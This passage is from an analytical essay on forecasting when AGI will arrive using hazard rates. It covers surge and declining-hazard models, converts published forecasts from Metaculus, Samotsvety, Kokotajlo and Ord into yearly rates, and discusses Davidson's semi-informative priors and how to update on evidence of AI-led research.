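Compared with the constant hazard, the surge now makes AGI more likely both before 2030 and after 2100, and less likely in between. The same thing happens in data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses Gus Hamilton's analysis, which replaced a constant hazard of failure with a Weibull curve, adding one parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6.

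If an agent completes half of all tasks of a certain length, a constant hazard implies that it completes 93% of tasks a tenth as long and 6% of tasks four times as long. With k at 0.6, the figures are 84% and 20%. So the falling hazard is worse news about short tasks and better news about long ones. (Zhao's warning about mixtures of easy and hard tasks applies to this curve too.)

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with the one METR uses, and METR's fitted slightly better. But the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time was twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at such high success rates. AGI forecasters should expect the same difficulty. Two of them can have good reasons to agree on the median and still disagree widely on the chance that AGI takes until the next century, because the median does very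 little to determine that chance.

Publishing two totals helps a lot. Davidson's central estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which Open Philanthropy's summary gives side by side, imply an average hazard of 0.52% a year from the end of 2020 to 2036 and 0.22% a year afterwards. Anyone can therefore see that the forecast includes a drop of more than half. (Part of it comes from Davidson's assumption that research inputs will grow more slowly, and part from updating on further years without AGI.)

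But forecasts with the same total probability by 2100 and nearly the same median can still differ for earlier years. When the total by 2100 is 80%, the falling hazard and the surge both have medians in 2045, only a few months apart, but one gives a 14% chance of AGI before 2030 and the other gives 22%.

### The length of the surge and the rate after it

The six-year surge and the drop to one-fifth were arbitrary choices. 80,000 Hours expects the decisive period to be 2028–2032, which suggests a surge of roughly two to six years from the start of 2027. It also expects that progress that used to take two years would take five to seven after the slowdown. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, the later hazard would be 29% to 40% of the earlier one. In a milder case, where only growth in compute slows, 80,000 Hours expects the same progress to take three to five years, which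 gives 40% to 67%. Both ranges imply a smaller drop than the one to a fifth.

The next table keeps today's hazard at 5% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Length of the surge | Hazard afterwards | AGI in the 2030s | No AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1% | 8% | 42% |
| 6 years | 1% | 17% | 38% |
| 10 years | 1% | 27% | 32% |
| 6 years | 0.5% | 15% | 53% |
| 6 years | 2% | 22% | 19% |
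| 6 years | 3.3% | 27% | 8% |

The length of the surge has more effect on the 2030s, but the later rate has far more effect on the tail. An extra year of surge replaces a year at 1% with a year at 5%, which adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard by both 2040 and 2100. Raising the later rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.07 by 2040, less than two extra years of surge, and 0.68 by 2100, as much as seventeen extra years.

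The bottom row shows the mild end of 80,000 Hours' range, a drop to two-thirds. It gives an 8% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2100, compared with 38% for a drop to a fifth. Forecasters who expect either drop could say that the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially around 2032, so a forecast for the late century also needs a number for the later rate. That rate is harder to estimate than the earlier one because it has to cover nearly seventy years of research under conditions nobody has seen yet.

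If the total probability by 2100 stays at 80%, changing the later rate can't change the probability after 2100, so it changes the probability before 2030 instead. Raising the later rate from a tenth to two-fifths of the surge rate cuts the chance of AGI in 2027–2029 from 31% to 14%, but the chance in the 2030s only falls from 26% to 21%. The length of the surge still matters most for the 2030s. When the later rate is a fifth of the surge rate, lengthening the surge from three years to ten raises the chance of AGI in the 2030s from 13% to 34%.

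### An uncertain end to the surge

Nobody can know that a surge will end at the end of 2032. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to last any whole number of years from two to ten, so that the average is still six. The hazard is 5% until the surge ends and 1% afterwards.

At the start of any year, the predictive hazard is the average of 5% and 1%, weighted by how likely it is that the surge is still going. The weights have to take account of the absence of AGI, which is slightly more probable if the surge ended early. At the start of 2033, for example, five of the nine possible lengths are over. Their combined weight is 5.43, compared with 4 for the longer ones, so the predictive hazard is

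(4 × 5% + 5.43 × 1%)/9.43 = 2.7%

| Start of | Predictive hazard if there is no AGI yet |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.0% |
| 2029 | 4.6% |
| 2031 | 3.6% |
| 2033 | 2.7% |
| 2035 | 1.8% |
| 2037 | 1.0% |

As with an uncertain start date, averaging turns the sudden change into a slope, here about half a percentage point a year. A smooth published curve therefore doesn't show that its author expects a gradual slowdown.

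The smoothing has almost no effect on the totals. The chance of AGI in the 2030s is 17% and the chance of none by the end of 2100 is 38%, the same as for a surge of exactly six years. Forecasters who only want probabilities by decade can pick a sensible average length for the surge and focus on estimating the later rate.

### If 2033 arrives without AGI

Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and that they may then write off anyone who mentioned that year. It would be unfair to treat a forecaster who expected a surge in the hazard until the end of 2032 this way if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2033. A hazard of 5% a year for six years gives only a 26% chance of AGI, so its absence was the likelier outcome. Even the 8.2% surge gives a 61% chance of no AGI by then.

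The forecast should still change, and it helps to separate the chance of AGI eventually from the chance of AGI soon. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analysed how these two chances move in a search like the one for the lost key, except that the object may not be in any of the drawers. In their example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If L is the initial chance that it is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already searched, then

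P(in the desk) = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

P(in the next drawer) = L/(n − iL)

Each empty drawer should make the searcher less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%, because only one drawer is left.

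AGI would behave like the letter if its 80% probability were spread evenly over the 74 years to the end of 2100. As long as AGI had not arrived, the chance of it arriving within the next year would rise from 1.1% at the start of 2027 to 1.2% in 2033 and 3.4% in 2090, while the chance of it arriving by the end of 2100 would fall from 80% to 79% and then 37%. 80,000 Hours thinks it is natural to assume a roughly even spread, with AGI about as likely in one five-year period as in the next, but doubts that this is correct.

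The short-term chance doesn't rise like this under the other shapes. The next table shows what each forecaster should believe at the start of 2033 if there is still no AGI.

| Hazard | What the forecasters agreed on in 2027 | Chance of AGI in 2033–2039 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% a year in 2027 | 30% | 97% |
| Falling | 5% a year in 2027 | 21% | 72% |
| Surge | 5% a year in 2027 | 7% | 49% |
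| Constant | 80% by 2100 | 14% | 77% |
| Falling | 80% by 2100 | 22% | 74% |
| Surge | 80% by 2100 | 11% | 67% |

The surge gives the lowest chance of AGI in the rest of the 2030s in both halves of the table. Someone who raised their near-term forecast in 2027 because of a surge should therefore be ready to lower it a lot in 2033 if AGI has not arrived. With the 8.2% surge, the hazard drops by four-fifths, and the chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 80% to 67%. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard has no reason to change the yearly rate, and their chance of AGI by 2100 falls slightly only because six of the 74 years have passed.

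Whether six years without AGI are evidence against the surge depends on whether the models were given the same starting hazard or the same probability of AGI by 2100. If the constant hazard and the surge both started at 5%, they were identical until the end of 2032, so the six years are not evidence for either. If both gave 80% by 2100, six years without AGI were more probable under the constant hazard (88%) than under the surge (61%). In that case, equal initial weights on the constant hazard, the falling hazard and the surge would shift to 39%, 34% and 27%.

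The surge and the falling hazard also aren't really rivals, because the underlying hazard and the forecaster's estimate of it can both fall. Suppose the forecaster is unsure of the surge's level and uses a gamma prior with one virtual success and a mean of 5%, and each year after 2032 counts as a fifth of a surge year. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2100 is then

20/(20 + 6 + 68/5) = 51%

compared with 38% when the forecaster was sure of the level. At the start of 2033, the expected hazard would be 0.77% instead of 1%, and the chance of AGI by 2100 would be down to 34%. The six years without AGI are evidence that the surge was weaker than it looked, and if the later rate is tied to the surge rate, that will be lower too.

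The date is only a stand-in for slower growth in compute and research, which forecasters can check directly. Under the nine equally likely lengths, the chance that the surge is still going in early 2033 is 44% as estimated in 2027 and 42% after six years without AGI. The chance of AGI in 2033–2039 is then 10%. If data on chips and training runs showed that growth had already slowed, that forecast should fall to 7%. If growth was as fast as ever, it should rise to 16%, despite the six years without AGI.

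## What hazard rates do current forecasts imply?

Real forecasters seldom publish a hazard rate. They usually give the chance of AGI by a few dates, or the dates by which that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Either kind of forecast gives the average hazard between two dates, a and b:

average hazard = log[S(a)/S(b)] / (b − a)

S is the chance that AGI has not arrived by a given date, and it equals 1 on the day of the forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 63% chance by the end of 2050. S falls from 0.69 to 0.37 over those twenty years, so the average hazard is ln(0.69/0.37)/20, or 3.1% a year.

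Over short periods, the implied hazard rate is sensitive to the exact deadline. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%, with AGI meaning AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. For a forecast made in mid-2026, that would imply a hazard of 58% a year if the deadline is the start of 2027, and 19% a year if it is the end. The calculations below assume the end of the year wherever the forecaster didn't specify.

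Some published percentages can't be converted to hazard rates because they aren't anyone's probability of AGI. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. An expert could expect that and still be certain that the scenario would not happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Treating these shares of respondents as one person's probabilities would give a hazard of 16% a year for the 2030s, which may not match any respondent's view.

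Fitting a curve to a forecast can also change when its hazard rate peaks. In its 2023 review of forecasts, Epoch AI filled in missing values by fitting a gamma distribution to the dates each forecaster had given. Holden Karnofsky had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those figures imply a hazard that is highest between 2036 and 2060, unless "more than 10%" meant more than about 23%. Epoch AI fitted its curve to only the 2060 and 2100 figures and got 24% by 2030, with a higher hazard before 2030 than after it.

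### Forecasts from around the release of ChatGPT

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median answers of about 30 superforecasters and about a dozen experts. The forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

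Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters who had done well in earlier contests, met the following January. Eight members forecast when an AI could pass as human under hostile questioning, if the human it was compared with knew more than 95% of people do and could consult experts.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard, 2031–2050 | Yearly hazard, 2051–2100 |
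|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 1%, 20.5%, 74.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Tournament experts | 3%, 45.5%, 85% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Samotsvety | 31%, 63%, 81% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The superforecasters and Samotsvety nearly agree about the century as a whole, but the superforecasters' hazard rises almost twentyfold while Samotsvety's falls by more than two-thirds. The superforecasters' hazard also rises on another tournament question, so the rise isn't specific to the question about Bostrom. This other question asked for the date of an AI that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning an Atari game quickly. The superforecasters gave that a 5% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 95% by 2120, which implies hazards of 0.4%, 2.6% and 3.8% a year in the periods ending at those dates.

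The definition did affect the level a great deal. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, when it meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. If the hazard in the Bostrom question is flat after 2050, it implies about 50% by the same date. (The survey offered no reward for accuracy, which may explain part of the gap.)

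Samotsvety's previous forecast, made months earlier, gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. Those figures imply a nearly constant hazard of 1.9% a year until late 2042 and 1.6% a year after that. By January the median was 2041 and the hazard before 2031 had more than doubled. The team attributed the change partly to spending time with the latest AI systems and partly to relying less on Laplace's law and semi-informative priors, although some members still gave them substantial weight.

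The team's average also combines very different views. One member's figures imply hazards of 3.8%, 2.8% and 3.6% for the three periods, which is close to constant. Another's imply hazards of 6.2%, 4.5% and 0.3%. This second forecaster was one of two who gave AGI only an 80–90% chance of ever arriving, because a catastrophe might prevent it. Neither could name a date by which the chance would reach 90%, so the team's average for that date, 2164, leaves out two of the forecasts with the longest tails.

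The method of combining forecasts can change the hazard after 2050. Samotsvety averaged its members' forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds and got an 82% chance by 2100. Epoch AI used the same kind of average but first fitted a curve to each member's answers, and got 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. This doubles the later hazard from 1.3% to 2.6% a year, and the curves must account for most of the difference.

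### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) pools users' forecasts of when a system will first meet its four conditions for general AI. In August 2025, the pooled forecast gave a 25% chance by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will match or outdo the best human experts at almost any cognitive task. In the March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. The chance is 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. The cumulative chance reaches 90% some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, which is for transformative AI, has a median of 2038. It gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years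 and a 10% chance that arrival takes more than a hundred years.

| Forecast | First period | Second period | Third period | Fourth period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 12% a year to November 2027 | 9% to July 2032 | 7% to December 2041 | 2% to 2199 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 12% a year to January 2029 | 17% to January 2033 | 11% to January 2037 | at most 6% to the 90% date |
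| Ord, March 2026 | 4% a year to early 2029 | 6% to 2038 | 2% to 2126 | |

Metaculus's median date for general AI has continued to fluctuate. By the end of October 2025 it was June 2033, according to the question page (Anthony, 2020). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a probability of 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page shows a median of September 2032 in mid-March. The average hazard up to the median was therefore 10% a year in August, 9% in October and 11% in March. It was 1.4% when the median was 50 years away.

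A forecaster's median can move later even if their hazard rate hasn't changed. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the median is always 6.9 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* found that several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. This effect probably explains some of the movement in 2025. But Metaculus's median moved eleven months later in less than three months, which a constant hazard can't explain. A median can move earlier only if the forecaster raises the hazard for at least some period.

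The largest recent change came from the AI Futures Project, whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo then put the chance of AI that beats top experts by the end of 2027 at 23%, a hazard of 19% a year.

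In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) raised their estimate of the chance of such AI before 2028 to between 35% and 65% in November, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. With less than fourteen months left, this implies a rate of 0.38 to 0.92 a year, at least double Kokotajlo's August rate. They also think a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers, is likely in 2027. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50%, the rate is at least 0.61 a year, compared with 0.29 in August for Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it leaves out that competing risk.

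A forecast for a single date doesn't determine whether the hazard rises or falls afterward. The middle of the November range, a 50% chance by the end of 2027, implies a rate of 0.61. If the rate stays at that level, the chance reaches 85% by the end of 2029. If it drops to 0.10 in 2028, about what Kokotajlo's March forecast implied for the mid-2030s, the chance reaches only 59% by the end of 2029, and there is a 15% chance of no such AI by the end of 2039.

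### Where the hazard peaks

Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but the hazard is higher in the following presidential term because it is conditional on no such AI having arrived yet. The hazard's peak is hard to locate more precisely. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and the average hazard between January 2029 and the median is 38% if that means the start of the year, or 19% if it means the end.

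In Kokotajlo's distribution, the hazard drops by a third after January 2033, and from 2037 it averages at most 37% of its peak. This is close to the slowdown 80,000 Hours expects if AI hasn't taken over much of AI research by 2028–2032, though the reason for its shape can't be inferred from the distribution alone. Ord's hazard peaks later and lower, and after 2038 it is 29% of the pre-2038 rate.

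The drop might not come in 2038, however, because that year is only Ord's median. If the hazard stayed at about 6% until 2050 and then fell to 1.2%, his median and 80% interval would be the same.

Ord's forecast is also surprisingly close to Sevilla and Erdil's repaired version of Laplace's rule. With a clock that started twelve years ago, the rule gives a median wait of 12 years and a 90% chance within 108 years. Ord's corresponding figures are 12 and 100 years. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that uncertainty about a constant rate would be enough to produce a tail this long, without any future slowdown. The two differ more in the near term, with the rule giving a 10% chance within 16 months and Ord giving the same chance within three years. An AI developer can see that some systems are still far from ready, but the rule can't take that into account.

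The hazard rate implied by the Metaculus forecast falls from the start, while the one implied by the 2022 superforecasters' forecast never falls. The hazard in a pooled forecast can fall even if no individual forecaster expects it to. For example, if one forecaster expects a constant hazard of 10% a year and another a constant 1%, and both get equal weight, their combined hazard starts at 5.5%. After twenty years without AGI it drops to 2.3%, because by then the forecaster with the lower hazard is much more likely to be right. The same effect occurs among patients in the tumour example.

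### Ord's case for broad distributions

Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a forecast with this sort of spread. One reason is that informed, intelligent people from different fields, with different kinds of evidence, disagree about when AGI will arrive. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates has to think that their equals are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than they do, but among equals this happens about half the time.

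Ord's other reason is that most of the experts who disagree have broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord notes that their distributions overlapped a lot and had the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Stretching a distribution to three times its length cuts the hazard to a third and makes each rise or fall take three times as long to arrive. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three forecasts is a reasonable approach.

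Even forecasters known for early dates agree with much of this. In January 2026, AI Futures Project stressed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it could not confidently predict a specific year, and objected to news reports that it had been sure of 2027.

The breadth of a forecast affects how people should plan. Ord thinks that someone who planned only for the next presidential term, because it is the most likely one in Kokotajlo's forecast, would ignore a 28% chance of having too little time and a 37% chance of having much more. Uncertainty also doesn't justify a government choosing whichever date suits it. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't.

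The argument from disagreement is weaker if some forecasters have better records. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd gives little weight to the superforecasters of 2022 because they got the growth of compute badly wrong and had earned their reputations by forecasting near-term politics.

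That is a good reason to give the 2022 superforecasters less weight than everyone else in an average, and it supports a higher hazard for the next few years. It matters less for the tail, because eighteen months of benchmark results can't show who is right about the chance that AGI takes until 2080. A forecaster who expected too little progress by 2026 could still be right that some obstacle will take decades to overcome.

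### Why some forecasters expect a long tail

Ord's main reason is that nobody knows how much is left to do. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but there may be one more layer of abilities to learn or ten. Even if the length of tasks that AI can do keeps growing exactly on trend, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. Ord's median was still 2038, and he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

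Recent gains have also been concentrated in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers and an AI can practise on a huge scale. In Ord's counterexample, an AI learning to run a café by the same method might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If AIs can't practise most other work this way, progress there could be much slower, which would delay AGI.

Ord expects growth in compute to slow too. He adds that if larger and better-trained models haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need new concepts whose timing nobody can predict. Several teams in the 2022 tournament made the same argument about deep learning, and some forecasters added that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Epoch AI similarly explains that models such as Davidson's have long tails because they leave room for several unforeseen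 breakthroughs.

Most forecasters who expect AGI soon think either that it requires no new concepts or that AI will help find them. The first view appeared in the 2022 tournament as the "scaling hypothesis", that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Lifland and colleagues rely more on AI helping with research. They extrapolate that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between early 2027 and mid-2028, and several of their extrapolations don't include any further speedup of research by AI. If AI does speed up research further, an obstacle that would have taken human researchers thirty years might take far less.

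Ord argues that even if AI could replace every human researcher, progress might level off as the problems became more complex. For Ord, this depends largely on whether AI research is mostly hill-climbing (a series of small, measurable improvements) or requires rare creative ideas. Current systems may be able to hill-climb, but Ord thinks they have not yet shown that they can produce such ideas. A forecaster who thinks hill-climbing is enough should assign AGI a high hazard rate now and a short tail, since little would remain that could delay it for decades.

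There is also a case for a hazard that stays low and then rises, as the superforecasters' did. Cotra's biological-anchors model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute for transformative AI. In caveats quoted by Hadshar, Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic in the very short term, because having the compute doesn't immediately provide the data, testing or regulatory approval. She expected it to be too pessimistic by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. On this view, there are more ways to succeed as time passes, which would raise the hazard unless the failure of the first route suggests that the others will fail too.

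## How much should such a prior count against direct evidence of progress?

Today's forecasters look closely at what AI can do, but Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it use only the fact that AGI has not arrived. A year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis would count as one more failure, the same as any year in the 1970s. Davidson's versions based on research and compute include the effort going into AI but still leave out the results. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the summary published with the full report, Davidson lists this as a weakness and accepts that some people consider the missing evidence the most important.

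### A bias that has changed direction

In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made the near-term figures too high. The AI of the time could not run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research as well as people, and Davidson didn't expect it to catch up within a few years. Davidson suggested the correction should depend on the size of the gap, how fast it is closing, how steady progress will be, and how confident the forecaster is about all of this.

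Davidson made a crude correction by ruling out AGI until the end of 2028, which roughly halved the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, from 8% to about 4%. But even in 2021, some of the evidence left out of the prior, such as surveys of AI experts, pointed to a higher probability than the prior gave.

By late 2026 the bias has reversed. A 4% chance spread over 2029–2036 is a hazard of about 0.5% a year. Ord's forecast, one of the more cautious recent ones, implies about 6% a year from early 2029 to 2038. Anyone who still puts the hazard near 0.5% must believe that progress since 2021 is almost no evidence about how close AGI is.

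An earlier forecast gave the prior more weight. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave AGI a 20% chance by the start of 2043 and 60% by 2100. Beckstead had prompted Davidson's research, and combined its estimate of 8% by 2036 with expectations about hardware and algorithms. Deep learning had impressed Beckstead enough not to rule out AGI within five to ten years, but not enough to move far from the other models. The forecast implies a hazard of about 1.1% a year until 2043 and 1.2% afterwards, compared with 0.52% and then 0.22% for Davidson's central estimate.

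### Objections to the trials

Other critics attacked the model itself. A LessWrong commenter could accept treating AI research as a series of trials, but thought it utterly wrong to give every trial the same chance of success. They called the first-trial probability useless because the chance of success later in a field can't be inferred from the chance at its start.

Another user defended the constant chance with the example of the light bulb. Edison tested thousands of filament materials, and each was about as likely to work as the last. The commenter answered that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making one. The light bulb became barely possible in the early eighteenth century and much more likely in the nineteenth, as people learned more about electricity and materials.

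The hazard of inventing the light bulb could have been flat during the few years of testing filaments and still far higher than it was in ancient Greece. That is a piecewise hazard, so the light bulb is a good argument against assuming one constant rate for AI since 1956, but not against hazard models in general.

Davidson's main reply is that the model doesn't need the trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance, judged from the start of research, that AGI arrives in the nth year is about 299/(299 + n)². A forecaster could adopt that curve directly as a belief about how long AGI takes, without mentioning trials. On this view, the forecast depends on the inputs, and another reasonable curve with the same inputs would give similar results.

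But Davidson considers this plausible only for someone with no idea how far away AGI is. Once a forecaster has evidence about the distance left, the forecast depends heavily on the form of the model. Davidson gives an extreme case in which AGI needs a thousand independent achievements and 997 are complete. If each of the last three follows Laplace's rule and has gone unmet since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 0.8%. With only one left, it would be 20%. The model assumes that the achievements' difficulties are unrelated, so the 997 successes are not evidence that the last three will be easy.

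The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), one of the academic reviews of Davidson's report, opens by observing that a less than ideal mathematical paper scatters its key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. Davidson is open about the assumption that matters most here, the first-trial probability, but it is hard to defend. Reviewers proposed many other comparison groups for AGI, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, and these would have given different numbers.

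The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern criticised the precision of the figures and the use of a single probability distribution. The same probability can describe a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known. Halpern thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other single number, but wouldn't have bet money on it. He also worried about events that would change the chance of success midway, such as a government turning against AI research.

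Halpern's larger question was how to act on such a forecast. He preferred to keep a set of weighted priors and choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret. Davidson replied with a toy example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted priors imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near.

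Averaging the priors gives investing an expected value of 3/5, so not investing is better. But the maximum regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so investing is better under Halpern's rule. A forecaster who has averaged everything into one hazard curve no longer has the information to apply this rule.

### Likelihood ratios

The standard way to combine a prior with direct evidence is to multiply the prior odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

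This example uses Davidson's 1/300 rule with yearly trials from 1956, updated to the end of 2026. For each period in which AGI might arrive, the forecaster estimates how likely it is that AI would be as capable as it is today if AGI were going to arrive in that period. The figures in the third column are invented.

| AGI arrives | Chance before considering capabilities | Chance of AI this capable by 2026 | Updated chance |
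|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 0.8% | 80% | 7% |
| 2030s | 2.6% | 60% | 17% |
| 2040–2100 | 13.3% | 20% | 29% |
| After 2100 or never | 83.3% | 5% | 46% |

(The last column adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

Updating the first row means multiplying 0.008 by 0.80, which gives 0.0064. The same products for all four rows add up to 0.090, and 0.0064 is 7% of that. The chance of AGI by the end of 2039 rises from 3% to 24%. In 2021 the first row would have had the lowest value in the third column, because if AGI were going to arrive within three years, AI should already have been much better than it was.

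The prior still matters after all this. A forecaster who starts the clock in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 goes from 17% to 53% by the end of 2039 on the same evidence. (If that forecaster chose 1/50 because of recent progress, the update counts the progress twice.)

The most important of the invented figures is the 5%, because most of the initial probability is in that row. If the chance of AI this capable existing when AGI was more than 74 years away were 20% instead of 5%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 would be only 10%. If it were 1%, the chance of AGI by then would be 39%. The result therefore depends mainly on how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were still very far off.

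Ord gives some reasons to think it wouldn't be so surprising. Besides the unknown number of benchmarks left, he tells Wiblin that an hour's conversation with a frontier model still contains at least one blatant error, and that models learn to give answers users find convincing, which can make them seem more capable than they are. An extremely intelligent AI might also lack the experience to run a large company or be a partner in a law firm. Ord thinks gaining that experience could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. But a 20-year delay would still put AGI well before 2100, so this argument moves probability into the 2040s more than into the next century.

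Forecasters can also easily count related evidence several times. Suppose AI's results in mathematics, coding and research are each three times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2039 as if it doesn't. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the chance from 3% to 49%. If the same improvement in the underlying models explains all three, the odds should only roughly triple, which raises the chance to 10%.

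With strong enough evidence, the prior would hardly be worth calculating. Davidson points out that nobody needs one to forecast the next iPhone's release once the date is public, or to forecast when a steadily growing quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, will reach a given target. AGI has no comparable date or target. Direct evidence should still dominate a forecast for the next few years, but the prior remains useful for the tail, where the question is how hard the remaining obstacles might be.

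### Multiplying the hazard by a measurement

Direct evidence can also enter through the hazard rate. Medical statisticians often use a proportional-hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(bx)

Here h₀ is a baseline hazard, x is a measurable quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure, and b determines how strongly x affects the hazard. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the hazard by exp(b).

For AGI, x could be the share of AI research that AI leads, from 0 to 1. Then exp(b) is the hazard if AI led all of the research divided by the hazard if it led none. Suppose the baseline hazard is 1% a year and the share is 26%, Anthropic's estimate for its own research in August 2026.

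| Hazard with all research led by AI, compared with none | b | Hazard when the share is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 1% a year |
| 10 times as high | 2.3 | 1.8% a year |
| 100 times as high | 4.6 | 3.3% a year |
| 1,000 times as high | 6.9 | 6.0% a year |

Doctors estimate b by comparing patients. For each death, they divide exp(bx) for the patient who died by the sum of exp(bx) for everyone still at risk at that moment, then choose the b that maximizes the product of these fractions. With no deaths, there are no fractions to multiply, so every b fits equally well.

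AGI's arrival wouldn't let us estimate b either. Only one world is at risk, so the fraction would be exp(bx)/exp(bx), which is 1 for any b. Assuming a constant baseline hazard doesn't solve the problem. Before AGI arrives, the best-fitting b is minus infinity, because that removes the hazard whenever AI leads any research. If AGI then arrived when the share of research led by AI was at its highest ever, the best-fitting b would be plus infinity.

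The record since August can't rule out even the largest b in the table, because at 6% a year AGI had only about a 2% chance of arriving between then and early December. A forecaster has to estimate b another way, for example by measuring how much AI speeds up research and assuming that the hazard rises in proportion.

### Has AI-led research begun a new regime?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

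AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If AI did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, which makes it 1.35 times as fast. A hazard of 5% a year would rise in proportion, to 6.8%. Research would go twice as fast when AI's share reached 50% and ten times as fast at 90%, so most of the rise in the hazard would come late. The speed-up could be smaller than 1.35 if AI's share includes extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

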